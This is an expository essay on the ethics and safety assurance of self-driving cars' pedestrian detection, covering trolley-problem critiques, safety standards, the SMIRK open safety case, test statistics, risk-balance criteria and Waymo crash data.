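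Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, argue that the trolley problem is a poor comparison for crashes involving self-driving cars. In the thought experiment, one person chooses on the spot, knows all the outcomes and can ignore questions of responsibility. With self-driving cars, many people set the policy in advance, knowing only the probabilities of the outcomes, and responsibility is one of the main questions they have to resolve.

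In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) makes the case on engineering grounds. Roff expects automated cars to rely on a model called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The software cannot determine the true state of the road with certainty, so it assigns a probability to each possibility, acts, observes the result, updates the probabilities and acts again, aiming for the highest total reward over time. Roff's forecast was too specific, because current driving systems use many other methods. But the criticism requires only that a system make a sequence of choices under uncertainty, as practically every driving system does.

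The kerb example shows how much it matters that a car can make a sequence of choices. At 40 km/h, a car covers the next 10 metres in 0.9 seconds and, at ten images a second, takes nine images of the object. At 20 km/h, it takes 1.8 seconds and captures 18 images. Slowing down adds less than a second, gives the software more evidence on whether the object is a child, and shortens the stopping distance. The person at the trolley switch can't gather more evidence in this way, because the thought experiment allows only one choice and all the facts are already known.

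Roff adds that training can't solve a moral dilemma. A learning system needs a reward that defines success, so engineers must know the right answer before they can train the car to produce it. The system also has to fail many times to learn. One research team let a small drone crash 11,500 times while it learned to fly, and nobody would accept training a car that way to choose between pedestrians.

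Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, argues that the harder ethical problems are in mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing with a limited view or turning across oncoming traffic. A person makes such choices one at a time, but software repeats them across a fleet. Himmelreich also thinks that trolley cases are about finding a moral answer, when a society whose members disagree needs a political one.

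Roff gives a fair account of Lin's defence of the trolley problem, which is that thought experiments are supposed to be unrealistic. They isolate one assumption, such as whether numbers matter, as a laboratory experiment isolates one variable. This justifies using the trolley problem to examine principles, but it doesn't make the problem a good description of what a car does, and Lin's critics were mostly attacking the description.

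None of this weakens the argument about labels, because the car doesn't face a dilemma when it meets the child at the kerb. It can slow down and harm nobody. Goodall calls the trolley problem fairly straightforward compared with real driving, because it involves only one decision and the consequences are known.

### Whether only the designers decide

A simpler objection to the conclusion is that the car, like a speed hump, makes no decisions. When the engineers set the threshold for "child" at 4.8 per cent, they decided what would happen to an object with a 5 per cent chance of being one, and the car only carries out their decision.

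Moor answers a version of this by distinguishing the power to make decisions from the ability to make them. Many Americans have the ability to make presidential decisions, but only one has the power, because voters gave it to that person. Voters use a president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. The analogy holds for delegation, but unlike a car, a president can refuse, resign or change their mind about what matters.

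The stronger reply is that nobody chose the particular output. With a fixed threshold on a measured height, an engineer could work out in advance how the car would respond to any object. With a learned network, engineers choose the data, the categories, the training objective and the penalties for errors, but millions of numerical settings then produce a probability that nobody predicted for a particular child in a particular light. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong about the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends (2020) argue that even if philosophers agreed on the right response to one crash scenario, engineers couldn't simply write it into a learned system, and training the system to give that response might make it drive worse in other situations.

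Roff infers that the people behind a learning system have at best an indirect and distant responsibility for what it does. That seems too generous to them. Suppose tests show that a car fails to respond to 1 in every 10,000 children who step out in front of it, and that a fleet will meet a million such children. When the company puts the cars on the road, it knows to expect about 100 failures, though it doesn't know which children they will involve. Similarly, a hospital that writes rules for its emergency department doesn't foresee each patient, but people still hold it responsible for the rules.

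In a real case involving one of Uber's test cars, the engineers didn't foresee that the software would switch a particular woman's label back and forth, but the company knew that people cross the road outside marked crossings. The designers were answerable for that kind of failure even though no one chose that sequence of labels.

The objection is half right. The designers decide how the car will generally treat people, and the software selects what the car does about the person in front of it. It is reasonable to say that both "decide", as long as this doesn't shift blame to the software. Moor holds that computers can be causally responsible for their decisions but not legally or morally responsible, and that the people who use them have a continuing duty to ask how competent the computer is and why it should do the job instead of a person. Roff takes a similar view on one point, finding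 it absurd to say that a car has a moral obligation not to kill, but not absurd to question the engineers who chose its objectives.

The law has mostly taken the same approach. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for each self-driving vehicle, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way it drives itself. A revised EU directive on product liability, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether Moor's categories are still useful to regulators under the EU's AI Act and its liability rules. The categories probably matter less there than who made or operated the system, which can be established whether or not the machine counts as an agent.

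Moor (1979) would allow computers to make many important decisions, and even imagines cars that drive so much better than people that there would be a good argument for not letting anyone override them. But Moor holds that computers should never choose basic goals and values, or the order of priority among them. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that the two kinds of decision can't be separated, because values are intertwined with the way computers make decisions.

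A car that learns from human driving gives Johnson some support. Its behaviour implies how much worse it is to hit a child than to stop for a bin, even if nobody specified this. Suppose tests showed that it slowed for an object with a 5 per cent chance of being a child but not for one with a 4 per cent chance. By the threshold formula for the cost matrix, it would be treating a missed child as between 19 and 24 times as bad as a needless slowdown. That ratio would come from the habits of the drivers in the recordings, without the car reflecting on it and possibly without any engineer choosing it. Moor's rule can still work if it applies to people, who would have to measure the ratio before the car goes on sale and either defend it or change it.

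## How developers argue that a classifier is safe enough

Developers who have chosen a cost ratio still have to show that a car using it protects people well enough, and a high accuracy score doesn't show this. A classifier that labels 99.9 per cent of objects correctly could still misclassify a tenth of the children, if only 1 in 200 objects is a child. The score also counts an error 80 metres away the same as one 15 metres away, although the car has much more time to recover from the distant one. Safety engineers therefore start with the injury they want to prevent and work back to what the classifier must do.

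### From the injury back to the label

Suppose a car travelling at 40 km/h classifies a child at the kerb as a bin, predicts that she will stay put and doesn't slow down. She steps out when the car is 10 metres away. If the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s², it hits her at about 28 km/h. If the car had classified her as a pedestrian and already slowed to 20 km/h, it would have stopped about halfway to her.

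This chain sets a deadline for the classifier. Slowing gently from 40 to 20 km/h, at 2 m/s², takes 23 metres, and the car travels nearly 6 more during a half-second response. To slow to 20 km/h by the time it is 10 metres from a pedestrian, the car must recognise her as a possible pedestrian while it is still almost 40 metres away. A wrong label at 80 metres does no harm if the software corrects it by then.

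The chain also limits how often the label can be wrong. Let $B$ be the highest acceptable rate of serious injury per child the car passes. The rate of wrong labels at the deadline must then satisfy

$$p_{\text{label}}\le\frac{B}{p_{\text{step}}\;p_{\text{backup}}\;p_{\text{injury}}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{step}}$ is the chance that the child steps out, $p_{\text{backup}}$ is the chance that no other safeguard stops the car in time, and $p_{\text{injury}}$ is the chance that the collision injures her seriously. Suppose $B$ is 1 in 10 million, 1 child in 1,000 steps out, the backup fails 1 time in 10, and half of the collisions cause serious injury. The classifier can then be wrong about at most 1 child in 500, or 1 in 5,000 without the backup.

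These figures are invented, but a classifier's target does depend on the backup, so nobody can set a sensible one without knowing what the rest of the car does. The multiplication is also valid only if the factors are independent. A child who comes out from behind a parked van is harder to label and harder for the backup to catch, so the true limit is stricter than the formula suggests.

### What the standards cover

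Four standards cover different parts of this chain.

| Standard | Edition | Scope | A failure in that scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Harm from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems | A memory fault turns "pedestrian" into "bin" |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough | The network labels a child in low sun "bin" |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | AI components, including both kinds of failure | The training data contain too few children |
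| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | The safety argument for a whole vehicle that drives without supervision | The developer has no evidence about what happens after a wrong label |

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, a paper from January 2026, still cites these editions of the three ISO documents.

ISO 26262 covers design mistakes and broken hardware. A neural network that mislabels a child may have neither, since every chip and line of code can work as intended. ISO 21448 covers such failures under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the process, based on a draft of the standard. Developers list the ways the system could cause harm and look for the conditions that trigger them, such as glare. They test known dangerous scenarios, then search for unknown ones and add any they find to the known list. If the remaining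 risk is too high, they change the system. The process covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks.

The applicable standards depend on the component. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes software that estimates a battery's charge, and finds ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient because the system has no complex sensors. A pedestrian classifier also needs ISO 21448.

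ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the newest of the four. It extends the two older ISO standards to AI and covers requirements, data, testing and monitoring after release. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should derive requirements for an AI component from sources including the safety requirements they have given it, a definition of the inputs it will receive, and any weaknesses that appear in operation. The document leaves hazard analysis to other standards. ISO says that AI varies too much and changes too fast for it to set detailed requirements that would guarantee a low enough risk, so it offers principles for building an argument about a particular project instead. ISO already lists the document as due for revision.

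UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2023), covers the safety case. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. Developers break each claim in the argument, such as "the car slows for children at the kerb", into smaller claims until a test result, an analysis or a record supports each one. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, UL 4600 gives criteria for assessing a safety case but doesn't prescribe its form.

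*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and says this assumption doesn't hold for Level 3 systems. In the formula above, the assumption means treating $p_{\text{label}}$ as known. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) finds ISO/PAS 8800 the most thorough guide to the risks of machine learning, but concludes that the existing standards, including these four, don't fully cover the limitations of neural networks.

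### A complete safety case for pedestrian braking

Companies seldom publish their safety cases. Borg and colleagues therefore built a small braking system called SMIRK and published its code, data and safety case. They say this is the first fully open safety case for a machine-learning component in driver assistance. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

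The developers followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. AMLAS has six stages: defining the component's role in the system, setting its requirements, preparing data, training the model, verifying it, and putting it into the complete system. Each stage produces part of the written safety argument, and the six stages together require 34 items of evidence.

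SMIRK's radar detects objects on a collision course. If the car would reach one in under four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then compares the image with the training data, and a set of rules rejects impossible cases, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes at full power only if the object passes every check. SMIRK therefore doesn't brake for an object unless it classifies it as a pedestrian, even when the radar has detected it in the car's path. Borg and colleagues assume that other systems in the car would handle animals and other obstacles.

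Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. Missing a pedestrian could kill someone, though the driver can still brake. Braking for something that isn't a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking, could also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The requirements follow partly from these hazards. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the requirement to find pedestrians within 80 metres. The error rates have a weaker basis. The requirement to find 93 per cent of pedestrians comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They checked this figure for feasibility and in system tests but didn't derive it from an acceptable rate of injury, which illustrates the gap in ISO/PAS 8800.

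Borg and colleagues kept the driving conditions easy, with a straightforward rural road in clear daylight, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who was always upright and moved at constant speed. Even so, they generated 185 gigabytes of images and annotations. Each of eight simulated people appeared in the same 616 scenarios, and each of five plain shapes, such as a cone and a cube, appeared in 20. They trained the network on three adults. They held back a businesswoman, a boy and a male construction worker for the final test, which was run by engineers who had no part in development.

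| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK's network alone produced too many false positives. Adding the anomaly detector fixed this but raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Both figures are within the limit, and Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

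SMIRK's developers originally required that 99 per cent of five-image sequences contain no more than one miss, which would allow 1 per cent to fail, but they used a limit of 3 per cent in the test. SMIRK's failure rate of 2.3 per cent meets the test limit but not the original requirement, which casts doubt on their safety argument.

The construction worker is the bigger problem, accounting for about 92 per cent of the extra misses. Since all three people went through identical scenarios, he should appear in about a third of the images within 50 metres, which would put his miss rate at between 8 and 9 per cent. SMIRK would then exceed its 7 per cent limit for the worker, though not on average. The anomaly detector probably rejected him because his work clothes were unlike the casual and business clothes in the network's training data. SMIRK permanently treats a rejected object as an anomaly,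 so one rejection could cancel the braking altogether. The log of known errors includes distant children and partly hidden people, but not the worker.

The network did better with the boy. With the anomaly detector on, it detected him in 99.4 per cent of images within 80 metres, although it had never been trained on images of children. But this result covers only a single figure, in good light on an empty road.

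In the final stage, Borg and colleagues tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK began braking immediately in all of them, including four with the worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at almost its full speed of 16 m/s. A reviewer should query that impact speed, because a second of firm braking would normally take off about 7 m/s. The scenario still counted as a pass because the requirement was to start braking.

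The tests also included 13 scenarios with plain shapes, and SMIRK did not brake in any of them. Not braking counted as a pass, although the car drove into solid objects. This is acceptable only if another system would have stopped the car, which developers would have to prove in the safety case for a real vehicle.

SMIRK's safety case is more useful than a claim of 94 per cent accuracy because outsiders can check it and find problems like these. Outsiders can rarely check the safety cases of real products. Borg and colleagues report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that could imply liability. AMLAS also focuses on development, as *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out, so it is less useful once cars are on the road and new kinds of clothing, vehicle and street furniture appear. ISO/PAS 8800 adds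 monitoring in use and periodic review of the safety argument.

### How many tests are enough

Adding the repeat runs in which Borg and colleagues varied each number by up to 10 per cent, SMIRK braked for a pedestrian 50 times out of 50. That sounds better than it is. If a system misses each pedestrian with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of no misses in $n$ encounters is $(1-p)^n$. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

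$$(1-p)^n=0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a classifier has no misses in n encounters, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 50 test runs weren't a random sample of real encounters, but even if they had been, 50 successes in a row would leave room for a miss rate of about 6 per cent. To show that a car misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss, or about 47,000 if there is a single miss.

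SMIRK's final test used 208,884 images, which may look like plenty. But successive images of the same person tend to succeed or fail together. If each encounter contributes $m$ images and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ images are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The boy appears in about 69,300 images from 616 scenarios, or 112 per scenario. With a correlation of 0.5, these are worth about 1,200 independent images, and with perfect correlation only 616. Even that is generous if the aim is to learn about children in general, because all 616 scenarios show the same boy in the same jeans and sweatshirt.

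Failures on real roads can also be correlated, because a fleet operating in one city encounters the same school uniforms, bins and weather day after day. Thirty thousand successful encounters there support a claim that the classifier is safe in that city in that season, but they are much weaker evidence that it is safe in a snowy town with different bins.

Rare kinds of pedestrian are the hardest to test for. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 100,000 is a wheelchair user who pushes herself backwards, and the software misses every one of them. These misses add only 1 in 100,000 to its overall miss rate, so it could still easily pass the 1-in-10,000 test. Testing these wheelchair users separately to the same standard would take 30,000 encounters with them, or 3 billion pedestrians in all. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each encountering 1,000 pedestrians a day, would need 1,000 days. By then the developer would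 have changed the software many times, and strictly speaking each new version needs its own evidence.

Someone also has to know when a miss has happened. If none of a car's sensors detected a person, the car's log has no record of that person, and the miss goes unnoticed unless there is a collision or somebody reviews the recordings.

Developers can stage rare encounters on a track or in a simulator instead of waiting for them. This gives them enough encounters to test, but those encounters may not be realistic. Borg and colleagues gave all their simulated pedestrians the same radar signature and all their simulated shapes another, much simpler one. They acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. Simulating more wheelchair users, even ten thousand, also adds no variety beyond what the underlying models can produce.

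Large samples alone therefore can't establish that a classifier is safe for everybody. Developers can make it easier to show that a classifier is safe enough by building cars in which a wrong label does less damage. In the example above, the backup raised the tolerable error rate from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500, which cut the number of error-free encounters needed from about 15,000 to about 1,500.

### Making the label matter less

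The easiest of these measures is to keep an object's track when its label changes, as Uber did after the Tempe crash. With the position errors assumed earlier, two sightings give a walker's speed to within about 0.7 m/s, while eleven sightings over one second give it to within about 0.05 m/s. Software that starts a new track whenever the label changes loses that precision. However, keeping the track can mislead the software when it has confused two objects. If a child steps out from behind a bin and the software mistakes her for the bin, it attributes the bin's long record of standing still to her. Uber's rerun of the Tempe data can't isolate the effect of this measure, because the company had made other changes too.

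Another option is to brake for anything solid in the car's path, whatever its label. This rule would have applied to the cubes and cones that SMIRK drove into. The Cruise taxi had a similar safeguard, which triggered the brakes, but too late to help much. The drawback is that the car brakes needlessly when its sensors mistake steam, spray or a drifting bag for something solid. Developers can reduce this by using the safeguard only when a collision is otherwise almost certain, but then it prevents less harm. It also doesn't protect the child who is still at the kerb, because she isn't in the car's path.

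Independent sensor channels look very attractive in theory. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss 1 person in 100 and raise a false alarm for 1 harmless object in 100.

| The car brakes if | People missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either system reports a person | 1 in 10,000 | About 2 in 100 |
| Both systems report a person | About 2 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

So the same equipment can serve either aim, but not both. SMIRK works like the bottom row, since it brakes only when the radar, the network, the anomaly detector and the rules all agree. In tests, the anomaly detector cut false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but it added 2,762 misses.

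The figures in the table are also valid only if the two systems fail independently. If 1 person in 1,000 is hidden from both by a parked van, the miss rate in the top row rises from 1 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000, and better sensors of the same kind won't bring it down. A developer can show that each channel misses fewer than 1 in 100 with only about 300 faultless encounters per channel, but can't multiply those two results to claim 1 in 10,000, because 300 encounters can't show how often both channels fail together. Extra channels can also interfere with each other, which is partly why Uber switched off Volvo's braking system.

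Developers can also change how they score the classifier. The usual miss rate counts every miss equally. A metric weighted by consequence gives each person $i$ a weight $w_i$ that reflects how much harm a miss would probably do:

$$M=\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the detector misses the person and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a test has 900 distant pedestrians, each with a weight of 0.01, and 100 close to the car's path, each with a weight of 1. A detector that misses 10 of the distant pedestrians has a plain miss rate of 1 per cent and a weighted rate of 0.09 per cent. A second detector that misses 4 of the close ones has a plain rate of 0.4 per cent and a weighted rate of 3.7 per cent. A developer who compared the usual plain rates would choose the second detector, which is more dangerous.

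SMIRK's results show that an ordinary score can be a poor measure of the hazard. The scoring counted a detection as a false positive whenever its box overlapped the true one by less than half. With the anomaly detector on, most of the remaining false positives in the final test were detections of the boy at a distance, with a badly fitting box. Borg and colleagues point out that braking for him would have been right, so these were not cases of ghost braking.

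Instead of choosing weights by hand, a developer can run the planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how much the car's path and speed change. This ties the score to what the car does, but the planner's faults also affect the score. If the planner ignores children at the kerb, failing to detect them doesn't lower the detector's score. Hand-picked weights avoid that problem but, as with the cost matrix, somebody has to decide how much each kind of harm counts.

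### Putting the ethics into the argument

Most of these measures lower one risk and raise another. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander want developers to record why they chose the balance they did. British law requires developers to reduce a system's overall risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but several designs can meet that requirement and still divide the risk differently between groups such as passengers and pedestrians. Engineers have had no standard place to record their moral reasons for preferring one design.

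*A Safety-Case Approach to Ethical Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) proposed a separate "ethics case" to go with the safety case. The later paper gives a fuller template, adapted from four principles in a British defence standard. The template centres on the risk profile, a short statement of which risks the developer will reduce first, and the paper describes ten of them. The "exposure" profile puts a particular group, such as children, first. The "severity" profile gives priority to preventing disasters, even unlikely ones, and the "likelihood" profile gives priority to preventing the most common accidents.

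A profile can change how the classifier works. For example, a company that wants fewer fatal accidents makes its object detection more sensitive and accepts more false alarms. A company that wants fewer accidents of any kind chooses a steadier driving style and accepts rare missed detections. Both companies act out of self-interest, one because of insurance and the other because of its reputation.

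Two of the profiles are about fairness, and they can distribute risk differently. Suppose human drivers impose a risk of 10 units on pedestrians and 4 on passengers, and a developer can remove 6 units in total. "Fairness in improvement" removes 3 units from each group, which leaves pedestrians with 7 and passengers with 1. "Fairness in outcome" removes all 6 from pedestrians, which leaves both groups with 4.

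The template has five main claims for the developer to support. The invented example in the right-hand column applies them to the child at the kerb.

| Claim | What the developer has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The engineers followed a professional code of ethics | Audit records |
| B1 | The ethics of the car's behaviour are clearly specified and fit local law and norms | "Protect children near the road, at the cost of some needless slowing" |
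| C1 | The design reflects that intention, by way of a risk profile | Exposure profile for children; a missed child counts 20 times as much as a false alarm |
| D1 | The car meets the resulting requirements | Braking tests with children and bins, with separate results for each |
| E1 | The developer looks for new behaviour that conflicts with the ethics, and deals with it | The same tests after every retraining |

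Writing C1 in this form would require the developer to disclose that a motorcyclist behind the car bears some of the risk of protecting the child. A normal safety case could leave this hidden. Menon and Alexander think people need this information to give informed consent to the risks they bear.

The template is hardly sufficient, though, because it is more useful for informing regulators than for obtaining anyone's agreement. A passenger can read the document and decline to get in, but a pedestrian can't choose whether to encounter the car, and a four-year-old can't consent to anything.

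A more basic objection is that a developer can complete the template with almost any ethical position. Menon and Alexander intended this, because they want the record to include selfish motives as well as admirable ones. They reply that B1 requires the behaviour to fit the law and the public's expectations, so a purely selfish justification would look weak. But the developer writes that justification, and an assessor who shares the developer's interests may not question it closely. Menon and Alexander also accept that no car can be "100% ethical" and that the judgement is inevitably subjective.

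Safety cases in general have a related weakness. The people who write them set out to show that a system is safe, and people who look for supporting evidence usually find some. The official inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft in 2006, which killed 14 people, found that those preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. An ethics case could fail in the same way. One defence is to have reviewers look for reasons why each claim might be false. This is central to Assurance 2.0, the method used in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

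Menon and Alexander deferred a working case study to future work, along with how to choose and combine profiles. Until someone tries the template on a real car, it is hard to tell whether the template changes any design decisions or only describes them.

### When there is no label to test

AMLAS and the SMIRK requirements rely on an output, such as "pedestrian", that can be compared with the object's true class. An end-to-end network may not produce one, in which case a developer can't measure how often it misclassifies a child as a bin.

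The hazard is the same, however, so the developer can set a requirement for the car's behaviour instead. For the child at the kerb, the requirement might be that the car is doing no more than 20 km/h by the time it is 10 metres from her. This doesn't depend on a label and applies equally to a conventional system. The developer can still use the rule of three, counting failures to slow down instead of missed detections.

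ISO doesn't restrict ISO/PAS 8800 to particular AI methods or vehicle functions. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* finds that its statistical methods can largely be used with any technology, but adds that machine learning needs extra care to avoid overfitting, where a system does well on familiar data and badly on new data. Overfitting is a greater concern for an end-to-end network, because a developer who repeatedly tests it on the same staged crossing may end up with a network that has learned only that crossing.

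Replacing the child with a bin, as suggested earlier, is a useful test. A car that slows equally for both may be sensibly cautious, but if it slows for neither, it has failed. The swap has to look real, because a network that works from raw images might respond to an artefact of the simulator. Borg and colleagues had a mild form of this problem. Their simulated world contained almost nothing they had not put there, and they had to add images of cylinders to the training data before the network could tell people from plain shapes.

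A developer can also add a separate program that brakes if the network's path conflicts with an obstacle that lidar detects. This program is simple enough to test by older methods, and it provides the backup term in the formula. But it protects the child only once she is in the car's path. To slow the car while she is still on the pavement, it has to distinguish her from a bin, and the developer then needs a safety case for the classifier that does this.

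The main thing end-to-end designs lose is the ability to trace a failure. When SMIRK missed the construction worker, the published figures were enough to trace the problem to the anomaly detector. If an end-to-end car drives past a road worker without slowing, its developer may know only that it did so. The usual fix is to retrain the network with more examples of road workers. Retraining can also change how the car responds to children, wheelchair users and bins, so the developer has to test its responses to all of them again.

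## How much risk is acceptable, and who may bear it

Every safety case depends on a view of how much risk is acceptable. The most common view is that automated vehicles should cause less harm overall than human drivers do, which engineers call a positive risk balance. In 2017, the German government's ethics commission on automated driving made this a condition for licensing them. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, say that the German car industry has treated it as a guiding star ever since. (William Widen is a law professor at the University of Miami.)

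The criterion doesn't specify how much less harm is enough. Koopman and Widen cite a RAND report that popularised the idea of deploying automated cars once they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers. They also cite a study in which cars four or five times as safe as human drivers were only tolerable, and broad acceptance required a hundredfold improvement.

It also needs a fair human baseline, which is hard to find because risk varies with the road and the car's equipment. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A new car with automatic emergency braking may crash less than the average car even if its driving software makes it less safe than the same car with a person driving. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the braking system's benefit hides the software's harm.

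### What an average can hide

Suppose human drivers in a town injure 100 people a year, and automated vehicles that cover the same distance injure 60.

| Injuries per year | Human drivers | Automated vehicles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 10 | 15 | +50% |
| Everyone else | 90 | 45 | −50% |
| Total | 100 | 60 | −40% |

The new cars easily achieve a positive risk balance, but people on foot are worse off than before. This is risk transfer, and it can happen unintentionally, for example if a detector finds cars more reliably than it finds people.

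If $R_g$ is the number of injuries to group $g$ with human drivers and $R'_g$ is the number with automated ones, the overall criterion is

$$\sum_g R'_g<\sum_g R_g,$$

while a rule against risk transfer requires $R'_g\le R_g$ for every group.

The second rule can increase total injuries. Suppose the developer makes the cars brake earlier for pedestrians. Pedestrian injuries fall back to 10, but extra rear-end collisions raise the other injuries from 45 to 52, for a total of 62. The cautious design is better under the rule against transfer but worse under the overall criterion, and the two extra injuries each year are a real objection to it. The argument for it is that pedestrians shouldn't be put at greater risk by a service that mainly benefits the people inside the cars. A European Commission report on ethics took this view in 2020, recommending that no category of road user should face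 more harm even if the total falls.

A rule for "every group" also depends on how finely someone divides the population. If the cars changed nothing for 100 small groups, a test with a 5 per cent error rate would show about five of them as worse off by chance. Regulators would therefore have to name the groups in advance. The groups Koopman and Widen suggest include children, road workers, people with restricted mobility, people with darker skin and people who wear distinctive ethnic clothing.

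### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence concerns one company, Waymo, because it publishes detailed figures for the distance its cars drive without a human driver and other US operators mostly don't. The table compares Waymo's own analysis with an independent one from IIHS, *Rise of the machines*, by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026).

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless distance | 271.3 million miles, to June 2026 | About 50 million miles, 2021–2024 |
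| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with pedestrians | 93% fewer (7, against 93 expected) | 76% fewer (1 crash) |
| Crashes with cyclists | 86% fewer (9, against 65 expected) | 19% more (3 crashes) |

(Waymo's pedestrian and cyclist figures count only crashes with injuries, while the IIHS ones count crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police.)

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. The company gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figures because about 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that increase, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent, rather than 82.

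Seven pedestrian crashes occurred where about 93 were expected, a difference large enough to support a fairly firm conclusion. If the benchmark is right, the true reduction, allowing for chance, is likely between about 84 and 97 per cent. According to Waymo, an earlier peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles found reductions of 92 per cent for pedestrians and 82 per cent for cyclists.

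Teoh and colleagues read the narratives in the crash reports that NHTSA requires from operators and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Of these crashes, 22 per cent met this test, which left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. These cars' overall rate of such crashes was 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same places and years, but it ranged from 76 per cent lower in Phoenix to slightly higher in Austin, where there was little data.

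The IIHS study provides little firm evidence about pedestrians or cyclists. Its 95 per cent ranges run from 97 per cent fewer crashes to 69 per cent more for pedestrians, and from 62 per cent fewer to more than three times as many for cyclists, so both include no improvement. The pedestrian range also includes Waymo's figure, but the cyclist range excludes Waymo's 86 per cent reduction, though the two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash. The study is a preprint. Its authors are independent of Waymo, but they had to use mileage from Waymo and narratives written by the operators.

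Neither analysis suggests that Waymo has shifted risk onto the drivers behind its cars. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars were hit from behind 40 per cent less often than human-driven ones, though the uncertainty range just includes no difference. In Waymo's data, front-to-rear injury crashes fell by 48 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. People behind a Waymo car therefore seem to benefit too, but less than people in vehicles it meets at intersections.

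Hunter College research that appeared in July 2026 claimed that Waymo had more fatal crashes and injuries per mile than New York's other for-hire vehicles (Nessen, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers*, 2026). The researchers later retracted that safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. According to *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (Axios, 2026), inconsistent reporting means there is no common standard for judging companies' safety claims. IIHS president David Harkey says the present data system can't continuously monitor a large expansion (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

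### Empty cars, deaths and small groups

A driverless taxi often has nobody in it, so a crash can't injure an occupant. The taxi was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect of empty cars using reports from all operators. Among fairly serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28 per cent of those involving driverless vehicles and 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless vehicles with passengers, the 28 per cent rose to 44 per cent. Empty cars thus account for about 42 per cent of the apparent gap in severity.

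Jang's result concerns how bad crashes are once they happen, so nobody can simply subtract 42 per cent from Waymo's advantage. Waymo also points out that crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82 per cent, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Whether the car is occupied doesn't affect the pedestrian results either, because pedestrians are outside it.

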